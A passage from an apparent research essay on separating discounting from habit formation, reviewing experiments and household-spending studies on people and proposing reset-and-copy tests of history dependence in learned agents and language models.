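For example, suppose an agent starts a task and, one period later, chooses between a reward x at once and a reward y after one more period. It discounts by D(t) = 1/(1 + t), is naive or sophisticated, and has b = 1, so when it chooses, it compares x with y/2. If it takes x about 73 per cent of the time, then x − y/2 = 1, which fits both x = 2 and y = 2, and x = 6 and y = 10. At the start of the task, the first pair of rewards is worth 1 for x and 0.67 for y, so the best plan is to take x. The second pair is worth 3 for x and 3.33 for y, so the best plan is to wait for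 y. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer cannot tell which plan it would have wanted to follow.

With exponential discounting, valuing the options from the start rather than from the later choice multiplies both values by δ. Their ranking stays the same, so the later choice also shows which plan was better from the start. If a resolute agent always begins at the start of the task, its choices show which plan was better from there, but not what it would do if it began at the later choice.

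Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), Chan, Critch and Dragan (2019), and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) developed methods for inferring the rewards of hyperbolic discounters. Skalse and Abate note that none of these papers formally determines which rewards the data can distinguish. Such a method can return a reward that fits every observed choice even when other rewards would fit equally well. Skalse and Abate also assume Markovian rewards, so a craving can enter the inferred reward only if the recorded state includes what the agent ate.

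Observing the same agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. Skalse and Abate cite Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who studied this approach for exponential discounters in 2021. For the economists' version of the chocolate eater, one more environment is enough. If the log includes announced last days, and the agent eats on 29.5 per cent of those that follow a day without chocolate, the utility of eating in that state must be −0.87. On ordinary days the discounted future benefit of eating must exactly offset this, so 0.92δ = 0.87 and δ is about 0.95. The calculation assumes that the announcement changes the agent's prospects but not its taste for chocolate.

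## What experiments and spending records show about people

Unlike a log of choices, an experiment can record what people plan to choose as well as what they choose when the day comes. Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia questions A, B and C from the first section. Because the same students answered all three, he could check whether a student who departed from an earlier answer had non-stationary preferences, preferences that had changed between the two dates, or both.

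### The same choice four weeks later

The students came to weekly tutorials anyway, so they didn't need to make an extra trip to collect a later payment. In the first session they filled in lists of choices between $100 and another amount a week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in steps of one dollar. One list offered the $100 at once (question A) and another offered it in four weeks (question B). Four weeks later, the students again chose between $100 at once and more in a week (question C), without seeing their earlier answers. The switching point on each list is the smallest later amount for which the student would wait. Halevy also used lists with $10 in place of $100 and found similar results.

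A coin toss decided whether the answer to B or the answer to C counted for payment. In a tutorial of about thirty students, four received a payment from the $100 lists and the rest from the $10 lists. A student could hedge against the coin toss by answering B and C alike, and would then look time consistent. Halevy therefore ran a second version, with a five-week gap, in which the students did not know they would choose again and only the later answer counted.

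The table covers the 117 students in the main experiment and the 59 in the second version who finished both sessions and gave usable answers. "Same" means an identical switching point.

| Switching points | Properties that hold | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C the same | All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only A and C the same | Time invariance | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
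| Only A and B the same | Stationarity | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only B and C the same | Time consistency | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| All different | None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

By this count, 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second version were time consistent. Halevy's statement that at least half were consistent depends on a looser count, in which students whose answers differ by one dollar still count as consistent. The lists move in steps of a dollar, so a student who is indifferent at one step may switch there on one list and a dollar higher on another. With the looser count, the shares rise to 60 and 56 per cent.

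In the main experiment, about three quarters of the time-consistent students (41 of 56) also had stationary preferences. Among the time-inconsistent students, 25 of 61 did. The looser count gives 24 of 47, which Halevy describes as "about half". In the second version, the share was lower, at 35 to 38 per cent.

Only three of the 117 students and five of the 59 behaved like the quasi-hyperbolic agent, which answers A and C alike and is more patient in B. A researcher would also have predicted poorly from the first session alone which students would later change their answer. Of the 66 students in the main experiment who answered A and B alike, 25 changed their answer four weeks later, while 15 of the 51 who answered A and B differently did not.

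### What could have changed between the sessions

If a student needed $103 to wait a week in both A and B but $106 in C, something other than the delays must have differed between the sessions. Questions A and C involve the same delays, none and one week, so a fixed discount function of any shape predicts the same answer to both.

The students became more impatient on average. Their switching point for the same choice rose from $103.68 to $104.92 in the main experiment and from $103.27 to $104.41 in the second version. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. Simple carelessness probably doesn't explain the shift, because careless answers should be too low as often as too high.

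The experiment does not show whether the students' own past choices caused the change. Halevy neither varied nor recorded what they did between the sessions, and all of them lived through the same weeks of term. A new habit would fit their answers, but so would a shortage of cash or a discount rate that rose for reasons unrelated to the past.

Halevy found some support for the last of these explanations, a lack of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students refused every later amount in A or in C when the immediate payment was $100, and only four of them gave the same answer in both sessions. Even if a student was short of cash because of what she bought the week before, that would be an effect on her budget, not a history-dependent preference. Lack of cash also does not explain every change, because 15 of the other 53 students with stationary answers changed their answers too.

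The experiment did vary what the students had seen before they started. In the main experiment, 74 of the 117 started a week later than the others, after watching some classmates collect their money. Halevy's *Supplement to “Time Consistency”* (2015) describes a smaller trial from 2009, in which 4 of the 28 students in the early group were consistent but not stationary, compared with none of the 30 in the late group. Halevy conjectured that the early group had come to trust the experimenters along the way. For the main experiment he posted the consent form two days ahead to build trust, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. If he is right, the past mattered in the 2009 trial because it gave the students information.

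Ramsey's objection to money choices also applies to these lists, because a student who can borrow or save need not consume a payment on the day it arrives. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, who found that people were time inconsistent about when to do tedious work but not about when to receive money. He doubts this contrast because the participants made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online.

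### Dinners in a sequence

Each of Halevy's choices concerns a single payment, so these choices cannot show whether one outcome changes the value of another. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked people to make hypothetical choices involving several outcomes at once.

In one experiment, 95 Harvard students first chose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant. Of the 82 who preferred the French dinner, 80 per cent wanted it in one month rather than two. The same students then chose the order of two dinners, one French and one Greek, a month apart, and 57 per cent put the French dinner second. If a person adds up utilities weighted by month, both answers depend only on whether the first month has more weight than the second, so the answers must agree. At least 37 per cent of these students gave answers that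 did not agree.

The pattern was the same when "dinner at home" replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights, so mentioning it added almost nothing to what the students would eat and only reminded them that they were choosing between sequences. A researcher who estimated D from the single dinners would conclude that these students were impatient, while one who used the pairs would conclude that many of them preferred to wait.

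In a more direct test of consumption independence, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to choose between plans for five weekends. Each plan had dinner at home on any weekend that the table does not mention. The last column gives values from their model, explained below.

| Plan | Share choosing it | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| French dinner on weekend 1 | 12% | −0.6 |
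| French dinner on weekend 3 | 88% | 0.4 |
| French dinner on weekend 1, lobster on weekend 5 | 51% | 2.2 |
| French dinner on weekend 3, lobster on weekend 5 | 49% | 2.2 |

The lobster dinner in the last two plans raised the share of people who wanted the French dinner at once from 12 to 51 per cent. It should have made no difference to that choice, because both plans include it.

In the model, people like sequences that improve and also like good outcomes to be evenly spread. Let dₜ be the utility that a sequence still has in reserve after period t, compared with an even spread of the same total. The value of the sequence is

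Σuₜ + κΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|.

A positive κ rewards improvement, and a negative σ penalizes any departure from an even spread. (Loewenstein and Prelec write β for κ.) The values in the table assume utilities of 0 for home, 1 for French and 2 for lobster, with κ = 0.3 and σ = −0.5. With one fancy dinner, choosing the third weekend gives both more improvement and a more even spread. With two, postponing the French dinner improves the sequence but puts both fancy dinners in its second half, and at these values the two effects cancel.

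The museum visitors' choices about the French dinner depended on the lobster dinner that came after it. This violates initial-tradeoff independence, the condition in Koopmans's axioms that concerns later outcomes, whereas history dependence concerns earlier ones. Foreseen satiation could still explain part of the result, because someone who expects to tire of rich food has a reason to leave a long gap before the lobster. Satiation does not explain why 88 per cent postponed the French dinner when it was the only one.

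Loewenstein and Prelec offer two explanations for why people like improvement, and these experiments cannot distinguish between them. People may imagine living through the sequence, getting used to each level and feeling any drop as a loss, in which case their answers include a forecast of their own habits. Or they may react to the list itself and dislike any step down on it, whatever they would feel at the time.

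### Adding the same payment to both options

Psychologists have run similar tests with money. Urminsky and Kivetz (2011) added the same small immediate payment to a smaller, sooner reward and to a larger, later one, and found that people became more willing to wait. Discounted utility predicts no change in ranking, because the payment adds the same amount to both totals. Read and Scholten (2012) also compared choices with and without a payment common to both options.

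The small payment today is part of both options, and the person chooses before receiving it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the past matters, even though the payment comes before the other rewards. The dinner questions have the same limitation. All these experiments vary the stream that the experimenter describes, not what the person has already consumed or received. To vary that, the experimenter would have to hand over the small payment, or serve the dinner, before asking for the choice.

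An experimenter who used only described streams would miss any habit that people fail to predict, just as they would miss satiation in the agent that does not foresee it.

### Testing habit models on household budgets

Spending records include a household's actual past purchases, but a test for habits usually also tests the formula the researcher chose for utility. Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, avoided this problem with a revealed-preference test, which checks whether any well-behaved utility function could have led to the household's purchases.

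Suppose a household buys 10 packs of cigarettes in one quarter at a price of 1.00, and 12 packs in the next at 1.10, with both prices adjusted for interest. The life-cycle model is discounted utility with a lifetime budget and known prices. In this model, the household buys until one more pack is worth just its price, so one more pack must be worth at least 10 per cent more in the second quarter than in the first. But the household smoked more in the second quarter, so one more pack should have been worth less. Only a discount factor of 1.1 or higher could reconcile these two conclusions, and the test does not allow a discount factor that high.

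If smoking is a habit, the household can pass, because the 10 packs in the first quarter may have made cigarettes more valuable in the second. They may also have done harm that the household took into account. If a pack at 1.00 makes the next quarter worse by an amount worth 0.30, the household will buy it only if it is worth 1.30 now. Nobody observes this division of the price into a present and a future part, so Crawford's method searches for divisions that fit all the household's purchases, trying each discount factor on a fine grid. The household passes if at least one discount factor has a set of divisions that fits.

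Crawford applied the test to a Spanish survey that follows households for up to eight quarters. He tested 2,388 households that bought tobacco, each one separately. Only 4.6 per cent passed the life-cycle test, but 24.4 per cent passed when the model allowed for a habit that lasts one quarter.

This is weaker evidence for habits than it looks, because a more flexible model will fit more households even if they buy at random. Crawford therefore also ran the tests on simulated random purchases. The score in the table is the share of real households that pass minus the share of random data that passes, so zero means that the model fits real households no better than random ones. The lower rows come from *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves* (Cosaert and Potoms, 2024), a later study of couples in the same survey.

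| Study | Model | Real households that pass | Random data that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford | Life-cycle | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.015 |
| Crawford | One-quarter tobacco habit | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.002 |
| Crawford | Each quarter's budget on its own | 97.2% | 96.1% | 0.011 |
| Cosaert and Potoms | Experience only | 3.5% | 4.7% | −0.012 |
| Cosaert and Potoms | Experience and anticipation | 45.5% | 22.7% | 0.228 |
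| Cosaert and Potoms | Experience and memory | 79.5% | 70.0% | 0.095 |
| Cosaert and Potoms | All three | 96.4% | 87.9% | 0.085 |

By this measure, the one-quarter habit adds nothing, because random purchases pass the test as often as real ones. The higher pass rate could come entirely from the model's flexibility. In *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013), Demuynck and Verriest tested a model in which all past smoking adds to a stock that gradually wears off. They found that it predicted Spanish cigarette spending better than either the one-quarter habit or the life-cycle model. Cosaert and Potoms put this model's score at about 0.15.

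Failing the test is not strong evidence against habits either. Crawford used published prices and an average interest rate, which individual households may not have faced. For half of the households that failed, changing the interest rate by less than half a percentage point was typically enough to make them pass. He also warns that adding up purchases over a quarter smooths spending, which can make it look like habit.

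The test provides almost no information about patience. Crawford tried quarterly discount factors from 0.95 to 1, and each fitted nearly the same share of the households that had passed. The shares for the best and worst values differed by about four percentage points. This agrees with the theorems in the last section, which show that the discount factor is not identified when a habit lasts one period.

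Without an assumption about the form of utility, spending records cannot show whether today's tastes depend on past consumption (habit) or expected future consumption (anticipation). In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) proved that, without such an assumption, a finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases fits the habit model exactly when it fits the anticipation model.

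### Spending patterns that do not require time inconsistency

Cosaert and Potoms used four quarters of spending on eight kinds of goods by 1,880 couples and 172 single people. In their model, a person enjoys an event such as a restaurant meal before, during and after it. Scheduling the meal later in the planning period leaves more time for anticipation and less for memories. Because the time left to look forward to a meal shrinks as it gets closer, the model is generally not time consistent without a condition like the following. The weight on anticipation grows as the end of the period approaches, so that the person keeps to the plan.

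The version with experience and anticipation had the highest score, 0.228 for couples and 0.265 for single people, compared with −0.03 and 0.13 for exponential discounting. Cosaert and Potoms cite a score of about 0.07 for hyperbolic discounting from other work on the same survey. The samples and goods differ, so these comparisons are rough. Still, a model in which people carry out their plans did at least as well as one in which they do not, and Cosaert and Potoms conclude that explaining these records does not strictly require time inconsistency.

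The survey records purchases but not plans, so a household that intended to save in the spring and then did not would look like one that never intended to. The data therefore do not show that the households were time consistent.

The study also does not rule out history dependence. Cosaert and Potoms assume that the value of each event is independent of the others, so in their model a meal last month cannot make tonight's meal better or worse. They infer anticipation when spending rises over the year and prices do not fall enough to explain the rise. Restaurant spending rose the most. But they point out that a person who suffers from memories of past consumption, for example because she now feels its loss, would also postpone consumption. The two models have almost identical testable implications, so the apparent anticipation could partly be an effect of past consumption.

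### How strong habits are on average

Most studies of habit assume a formula and then estimate the strength of the habit. In the usual formula, utility depends on xₜ − γxₜ₋₁, current consumption minus a share of last period's. If γ is 0, there is no habit. If γ is 0.4, someone who consumed 100 last period needs 140 now to be as well off as someone who consumed nothing last period and consumes 100 now.

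Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 such estimates from 81 published studies. The estimates averaged 0.4 but varied widely, even within single studies. Those from macroeconomic data, such as national consumption, averaged 0.6, while those from individual households averaged 0.1. The difference was still 0.5 after the researchers controlled for 30 features of the studies. Selective publication is probably not the main reason for the variation, since an earlier version (2015), with 567 estimates, found no publication bias.

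The household figure is more relevant to whether a person's own past changes what she wants. National consumption combines millions of people with different incomes and news, and it can be smooth for reasons unrelated to habit. Some macroeconomic models also use external habits, in which people compare themselves with what others consumed rather than with their own history. In a working-paper version, Havránek and colleagues report that estimates of external habits are usually much higher than those of internal ones.

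The past may also matter a lot to some people even if the average is 0.1. If people form a habit for one good and tire of another, the effects can cancel in their total spending. The length of the period measured can affect the result too. Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, found no evidence of habit in the annual food spending of American households, but annual data would not show a craving that lasts a day, like the chocolate eater's.

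### When lasting differences look like habits

In the last section, a pooled log of frequent and infrequent chocolate eaters looked like evidence of habit, even though nobody's choice depended on the past. The economist James Heckman described this problem in 1981, writing that past behaviour can predict future behaviour "solely because it is a proxy for temporally persistent unobservables", meaning lasting differences between people that the researcher cannot see.

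In supermarket records of ice cream purchases, Ribeiro (2010), in *Consumer Demand for Variety*, found that a household's chance of buying was low just after a purchase, rose until the seventh day and then gradually fell. The decline could be a habit effect, in which people lose their taste for ice cream when they go without it. It could also mean that most of the households that had not bought again after two weeks seldom bought ice cream.

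A small calculation shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose half the households buy on 20 per cent of days and half on 5 per cent, and no purchase affects the next. On the day after a purchase, the chance of buying is 17 per cent, because most purchases come from the frequent buyers. After 14 days without a purchase, it is only 9 per cent, because most of the frequent buyers have bought again by then. The purchases would look habitual even though no household has a habit. If households did tire of ice cream after eating it, the same effect could hide this.

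Ribeiro used a model that allowed for differences between households and found that eating ice cream made people less inclined to eat more soon afterwards. A full freezer could also explain a pause after a purchase, but Ribeiro found no sign that these households stocked up during sales. The estimates come from 115 of the 548 households in the data, partly because Ribeiro excluded households with fewer than ten purchases.

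Panel studies, which follow the same households over time, can instead compare each household with its own average. Carrasco, Labeaga and López Salido (2005), in *Consumption and Habits*, did this with the Spanish survey to find out whether the link between past and present spending reflected habits or lasting differences between households. They concluded that it was important to account for the differences. The comparison removes the effect of anything constant about a household, such as a permanent liking for tobacco, but not the effect of circumstances that change and then persist. If a new baby raises spending on milk for several quarters, each quarter's purchases will predict the next even without any habit. Cosaert and Potoms kept only households whose number of children and employment status did not change.

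Short records can also make random purchases look like satiation. Suppose many people each buy ice cream on a random half of all days, and a researcher has three days of data on each person. For each person with a purchase on the first or second day, the researcher calculates how often another purchase followed on the next day. These shares average 5/12, or about 42 per cent, so a researcher who expected 50 per cent would wrongly infer satiation. The error shrinks as the records get longer, but eight quarters is still short, so a panel study needs a statistical correction as well as the comparison.

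Crawford's approach avoids the problem of lasting differences between people because it never combines data from different households. Halevy's does too, because it compares each student's later answer only with her own earlier ones.

### What each kind of study can separate

| Evidence | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same choice at two dates (Halevy) | A fixed discount function from preferences or circumstances that changed | Whether past choices, cash, trust or something else caused the change |
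| Described sequences and added payments | Separate valuation of each outcome from valuation of the whole stream | Whether a past that the person has lived through has the same effect |
| Revealed-preference tests | Households that some version of a model fits from those that none does | Habit from anticipation, and one plausible discount factor from another |
| Panel estimates of habit | The effect of past purchases from constant differences between households | Habit from circumstances that change slowly, or from stocks at home |

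None of these studies randomly assigned people different pasts and then asked them all three of Halevy's questions. If a coin toss decided which students ate chocolate the day before question C, lasting differences between students, the time of year and shortage of cash would affect both groups alike. Any difference between the groups' average answers would then have to come from the chocolate. To attribute that difference to taste, the experimenter would also have to make sure that the students learned nothing new about the chocolate by eating it.

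## How to test a learned agent

A tester can start two identical copies of an artificial agent, give them different pasts, and ask both the same questions about delay. The studies of people lack this experiment.

### Resetting, copying and assigning a past

A tester can return an artificial agent to its state before it answered a question, whereas a person usually remembers having answered. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to measure language models' confidence in an answer without leaving them any memory of it. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city. It then saw the question again, with its first answer either shown or replaced by "xx" and sometimes with advice added, and gave a final answer. The version with "xx" and no advice was the baseline, because the model's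 answer could change only through random sampling or small differences in wording.

Copying an agent shows what it would have done with a different past. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) had language models play a game of hidden roles, saved the state of each game at the start of every day, and replayed the day under different conditions. The model could respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should remove random variation, so the study also replayed each day unchanged to measure how much the results varied by chance.

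A tester can also write part of the agent's history. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a yes or no answer into a model's earlier turn and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the inserted answer might be to whether chess is a sport, and the model would then be asked whether chess is mainly a hobby. The "yes" and "no" versions of the conversation differed in exactly one token, the unit of text that a model processes, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. Armstrong compared the log odds of that answer, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer itself.

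### Where the past can act

A reset works only if it removes everything that carries the past into the present choice. This depends on the kind of agent.

| Agent | What can carry the past | How to restore a fresh history |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | The current observation | Restore the environment |
| Policy with internal memory | The current observation and the memory | Restore the environment and the memory |
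| Language model with a context window | The text the model can read | Start a new conversation without saved notes |
| Agent still in training | Any of the above, and the weights | Also reload weights saved before the history |

A memoryless policy chooses from the current observation alone. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) contrasts such policies with ones that use the complete history of observations and actions. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) points out that a memoryless policy cannot distinguish between different paths to the same state. If past choices seem to affect the policy, they must have changed something it observes, such as a score or the remaining stock. A memoryless policy can follow a different rule at each time step, so the tester has to compare choices made at the same step.

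A recurrent neural network has an internal memory, a list of numbers that it updates after every observation. If mₜ is the memory and oₜ the observation, then

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, oₜ),

and the action depends on both oₜ and mₜ. The memory changes even when the network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers froze the weights after training and cleared the memory before each new task, and the agent still adapted to the task as it went along. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, restarted the environment between episodes but kept the memory. A tester who restarted only the environment of such an agent would think it had a fresh history when it did not. The tester could also copy the memory of one agent into another with the same weights, and so transfer the effect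 of a history without repeating it.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so its history is the text in its context window, the text it can process at once. A new conversation starts a new history unless the software adds notes from earlier ones. If a conversation outgrows the window and the software drops the oldest turns, those turns can no longer affect the model directly.

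If an agent is still in training, its past choices can affect the data and rewards it learns from, and so change its weights. Starting a new conversation does not undo these changes, so the tester needs checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The tester can then train two copies of one checkpoint on different histories. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) applied the same measure to successive checkpoints of one language model to find out when in training a behaviour appeared. Training has to stop during the test, or the test may change the agent.

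### A two-by-two test

We devised the following test ourselves. It uses the two delays from Halevy's questions A and B and varies the past separately, as Koopmans's separability condition suggests. The agents and numbers are invented.

Two agents, D and H, each choose between 10 units of item A now and 14 units of item B one period later. Without a history, a unit of either item is worth the same, and utility is proportional to the amount. Agent D discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, and its history doesn't affect its preferences. Agent H discounts exponentially with δ = 0.95, but after using A repeatedly, it permanently values A 1.4 times as much.

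The options have to be different items. If both were A, the habit would multiply both values by 1.4, which wouldn't change which option the agent prefers. The chocolate eater was choosing between two amounts of the same good, and its craving affected that choice only because the craving passed while it waited.

The tester makes four copies of each agent. Two use A for ten periods, and two spend ten periods on something unrelated to A and B, so their history is fresh with respect to those options. All four copies go through the same number of periods because some agents, such as the resolute gym-goer, change their choices as time passes. One copy from each pair then chooses between A now and B next period. The other copy from each pair chooses between A next period and B the period after.

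Agent D gives weights of 1, 0.665 and 0.63175 to rewards now, in one period and in two. Agent H gives them weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.9025. The values of the options are therefore:

| History | A and B arrive in | D: value of A and B | D takes | H: value of A and B | H takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 and 1 periods | 10 and 9.31 | A | 10 and 13.30 | B |
| Fresh | 1 and 2 periods | 6.65 and 8.84 | B | 9.50 and 12.64 | B |
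| Habituated | 0 and 1 periods | 10 and 9.31 | A | 14 and 13.30 | A |
| Habituated | 1 and 2 periods | 6.65 and 8.84 | B | 13.30 and 12.64 | A |

An observer who saw only habituated agents choosing between A now and B next period would see both D and H take A. Measuring that choice more precisely would not separate discounting from habit, because for any degree of present bias, some strength of habit produces the same choice. D is indifferent when B is 10/(0.7 × 0.95), or 15.04 units, and H when B is 14/0.95, or 14.74 units, but the two amounts would be equal if D's β were 1/1.4, or about 0.714.

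If the tester knew the agent was either D or H, its choice with a fresh history and an immediate option would be enough to tell which. But the agent could be of another kind. An exponential agent with no habit takes A in all four cells if δ = 0.7 and B in all four if δ = 0.95. An agent with both D's discounting and H's habit takes B only when its history is fresh and both options are delayed.

Even after all four choices, two explanations can remain. Suppose an agent takes A only when it is habituated and A is immediate. It could discount exponentially and have a habit that disappears after one period, or it could have a weak present bias (β = 0.8) and a weak lasting habit that multiplies the value of A by 1.1.

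The result also depends on the amounts. If B offered 16 units, D and H would both take it in every cell, so a tester learns more by varying the amount of B.

### An equation for delay and history

In each cell, the tester adjusts the amount of B until the agent is equally likely to choose either option. Let R be that amount divided by the amount of A. The following equation, also our own construction, separates the effects:

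ln R = a + bF + cP + d(F × P).

F is 1 if both options are one period further off and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the agent has repeatedly used A and 0 if it has a fresh history. β, δ and the habit multiplier multiply values, so taking logarithms turns them into terms that add. For example, ln R for D is −ln β − ln δ when A is immediate and −ln δ when it is not.

| Agent | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
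| D: present bias, no habit | 0.41 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| H: exponential, lasting habit | 0.05 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Present bias and lasting habit | 0.41 | −0.36 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Exponential, habit gone after one period | 0.05 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Exponential with δ = 0.7, no habit | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant a measures how impatient a fresh agent is between now and the next period. A negative b means the agent is less impatient when both options are further off. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting would also produce a negative b, so the tester needs longer delays to find the shape of the discount function. A positive c means past use of A makes the agent favour A when it is immediate, while satiation would produce a negative c.

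The interaction d measures how the effect of the past changes with delay. If d is negative and cancels c, the habit may have faded by the time A arrives, or the past may have changed the agent's discounting. For example, an agent that discounts exponentially with a fresh history but becomes present-biased with β = 0.7 after using A has c = 0.36 and d = −0.36, almost the same values as the agent with the fading habit.

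The tester can separate these explanations by swapping the items, so that B is immediate and A arrives one period later. R is then the amount of A divided by the amount of B. The fading habit is gone by the time A arrives, so c falls to zero. If the past made the agent present-biased, the agent now favours B, and c is still 0.36. With H's lasting habit, c becomes −0.34 because the agent needs less of A. If c stays at 0.34 and d at zero after the swap, the agent may have acquired a habit of taking whichever option comes first, not a taste for A.

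*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also proposes to measure time preference with a forced choice between rewards of different size and delay. If the agent chooses partly at random, the tester can offer many amounts in each cell and use the choice frequencies to find the amount at which the agent picks each option half the time.

Comparing log odds at one fixed pair of amounts can create an interaction that does not come from the habit. Suppose the agent has present bias and a lasting habit, and its log odds depend on the difference between the two options' values, as in a softmax rule. The habit adds 4 to the value of A when A is immediate, but only 0.665 × 4 = 2.66 when A is a period away. The habit's effect on the log odds therefore shrinks with delay even though the habit does not fade. R avoids this problem because the two values are equal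 at the 50 per cent point.

If utility is proportional to a power of the amount rather than the amount itself, and the power is the same for both items, every coefficient in the equation changes by the same factor, so its sign doesn't change and a zero stays zero. But the tester has to measure utility first, as in Puig's procedure, to convert the coefficients into β and the strength of the habit.

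A c near zero may just mean that the history was too short. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports a test with 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 past rounds, along with different random seeds, lower temperatures and reworded prompts. Some models showed no effect at any length, which is stronger evidence against history dependence than finding no effect at one length.

### A unit that the past does not affect

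The equation compares A with B, so c would also be positive if using A made B less attractive. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by replacing B with a unit whose value does not depend on the history. In Puig's model, that unit is money. For a learned agent, it might be a score or a resource that appears in neither history.

The tester can check the unit in the same way as money in Puig's model. H should be indifferent between 10 units now and 10.53 next period, whatever its history. If the second amount differs between fresh and habituated copies, either the value of the unit depends on the past or the past has changed the agent's discounting. Repeating the check with an unrelated unit can help distinguish these cases, because a change in discounting should affect both units. Once the tester has a suitable unit, Puig's compensation method gives the values of A and B separately after each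 history.

### Equal information

Using A ten times may change an agent's beliefs, such as how good it thinks A is, as well as its preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) separates what an agent retains from its past into beliefs and tastes. Beliefs affect the agent's predictions and how it evaluates risk, while tastes affect its current utility and time preference. This separation holds only under additional conditions, and Haskell also describes agents for which the same memory affects both beliefs and tastes.

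The tester can reduce the difference in information between copies by letting each one try A and B equally often before their histories diverge. Puig describes early brand-loyalty experiments in which people first explored unfamiliar products and later alternated among the ones they preferred. Only the later switching is evidence of a taste for variety. Each question should also state the amounts, dates and reliability of both options.

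To check whether the fresh and habituated agents have equal information, the tester can copy each agent just before the choice and ask the copy what A and B will deliver. The tester then discards the copy, so the question cannot influence the agent that makes the choice. If the fresh and habituated copies make different predictions, the agents did not have equal information. A policy that can only act cannot answer the question, but if it can take in observations of outcomes, the tester could instead compare agents that used A with agents that only observed the same outcomes.

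Instructions can also make an agent's choices depend on its earlier choices for reasons unrelated to taste. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes models that made ten decisions under prescribed probabilities, with or without a record of their earlier choices. Several alternated almost regularly when they saw the record. The alternation may have been a way of matching the prescribed probabilities, but in a preference test it would look like satiation. Preference tests should therefore not instruct agents to make balanced or consistent choices.

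### Assigned and self-chosen histories

If agents make the choices in their own histories, an agent that often chose A may have liked A from the start. Assigning the histories at random removes this problem, but an agent may not treat assigned choices as its own.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to inserted text, using harmless questions such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text arguing for or against its usual answer, sometimes as a complete earlier turn. They measured whether the model identified the text as inserted when asked and, separately, whether it went back to its usual answer. Some models did one without the other. A tester should therefore record both, because a model that returns to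 its usual answer may make a habit look weaker than it is.

A tester can give a language model with fixed weights a natural history and still control which history it gets, because the model receives the same input whether it has just written the earlier turns or the tester has pasted in an exact copy. The tester can let many identical copies of the model choose freely, keep the conversations in which they happened to choose A often or rarely, and use those as the assigned histories. Lasting differences between the copies cannot explain the result, because they all had the same preferences at the start. Other differences in what the copies wrote could explain it, so the tester should look for them or remove them. The pasted text must also include any reasoning that the model could read when it made its next choice.

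The source of the text can affect how consistently a model chooses as well as what it prefers. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models trained as assistants were more certain of their next words when continuing their own text than another model's. Greater certainty could increase the log odds of a choice without changing the point of indifference, so the tester should estimate R separately for each kind of history.

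An agent may also behave differently when told that it has a choice. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay. In one set of conditions, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose which side to write for, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. In the other set, they demanded the essay. A tester could use the same wording for A and B, then compare agents that used A after being invited to with agents that used it after being instructed to.

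### The order of past choices

Reordering the same past choices shows what kind of record affects the agent. This requires at least two steps, and three steps distinguish more possibilities. The table gives three quantities that the value of A might depend on. The habit stock counts each use of A as 1, with γ = 0.5.

| History, oldest first | Share of A | Last choice | Habit stock |
|---|---|---|---|
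| A, A, B | 2/3 | B | 0.375 |
| A, B, A | 2/3 | A | 0.625 |
| B, A, A | 2/3 | A | 0.75 |

If the tester finds the same R after all three histories, the agent may respond only to how often it has chosen A, as Dolgopolov and colleagues assume. If only the first history gives a different R, the agent may be responding to its last choice. A habit stock would make R different after each history. The tester can also repeat a whole history. A second round of A, A, B leaves the share of A unchanged but raises the habit stock from 0.375 to about 0.42.

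Schiraldi and Levy explain that the usual analysis of a choice log does not use the order in which pairs of states and choices occur. Their method does use the order, so it needs a memory of at least two periods.

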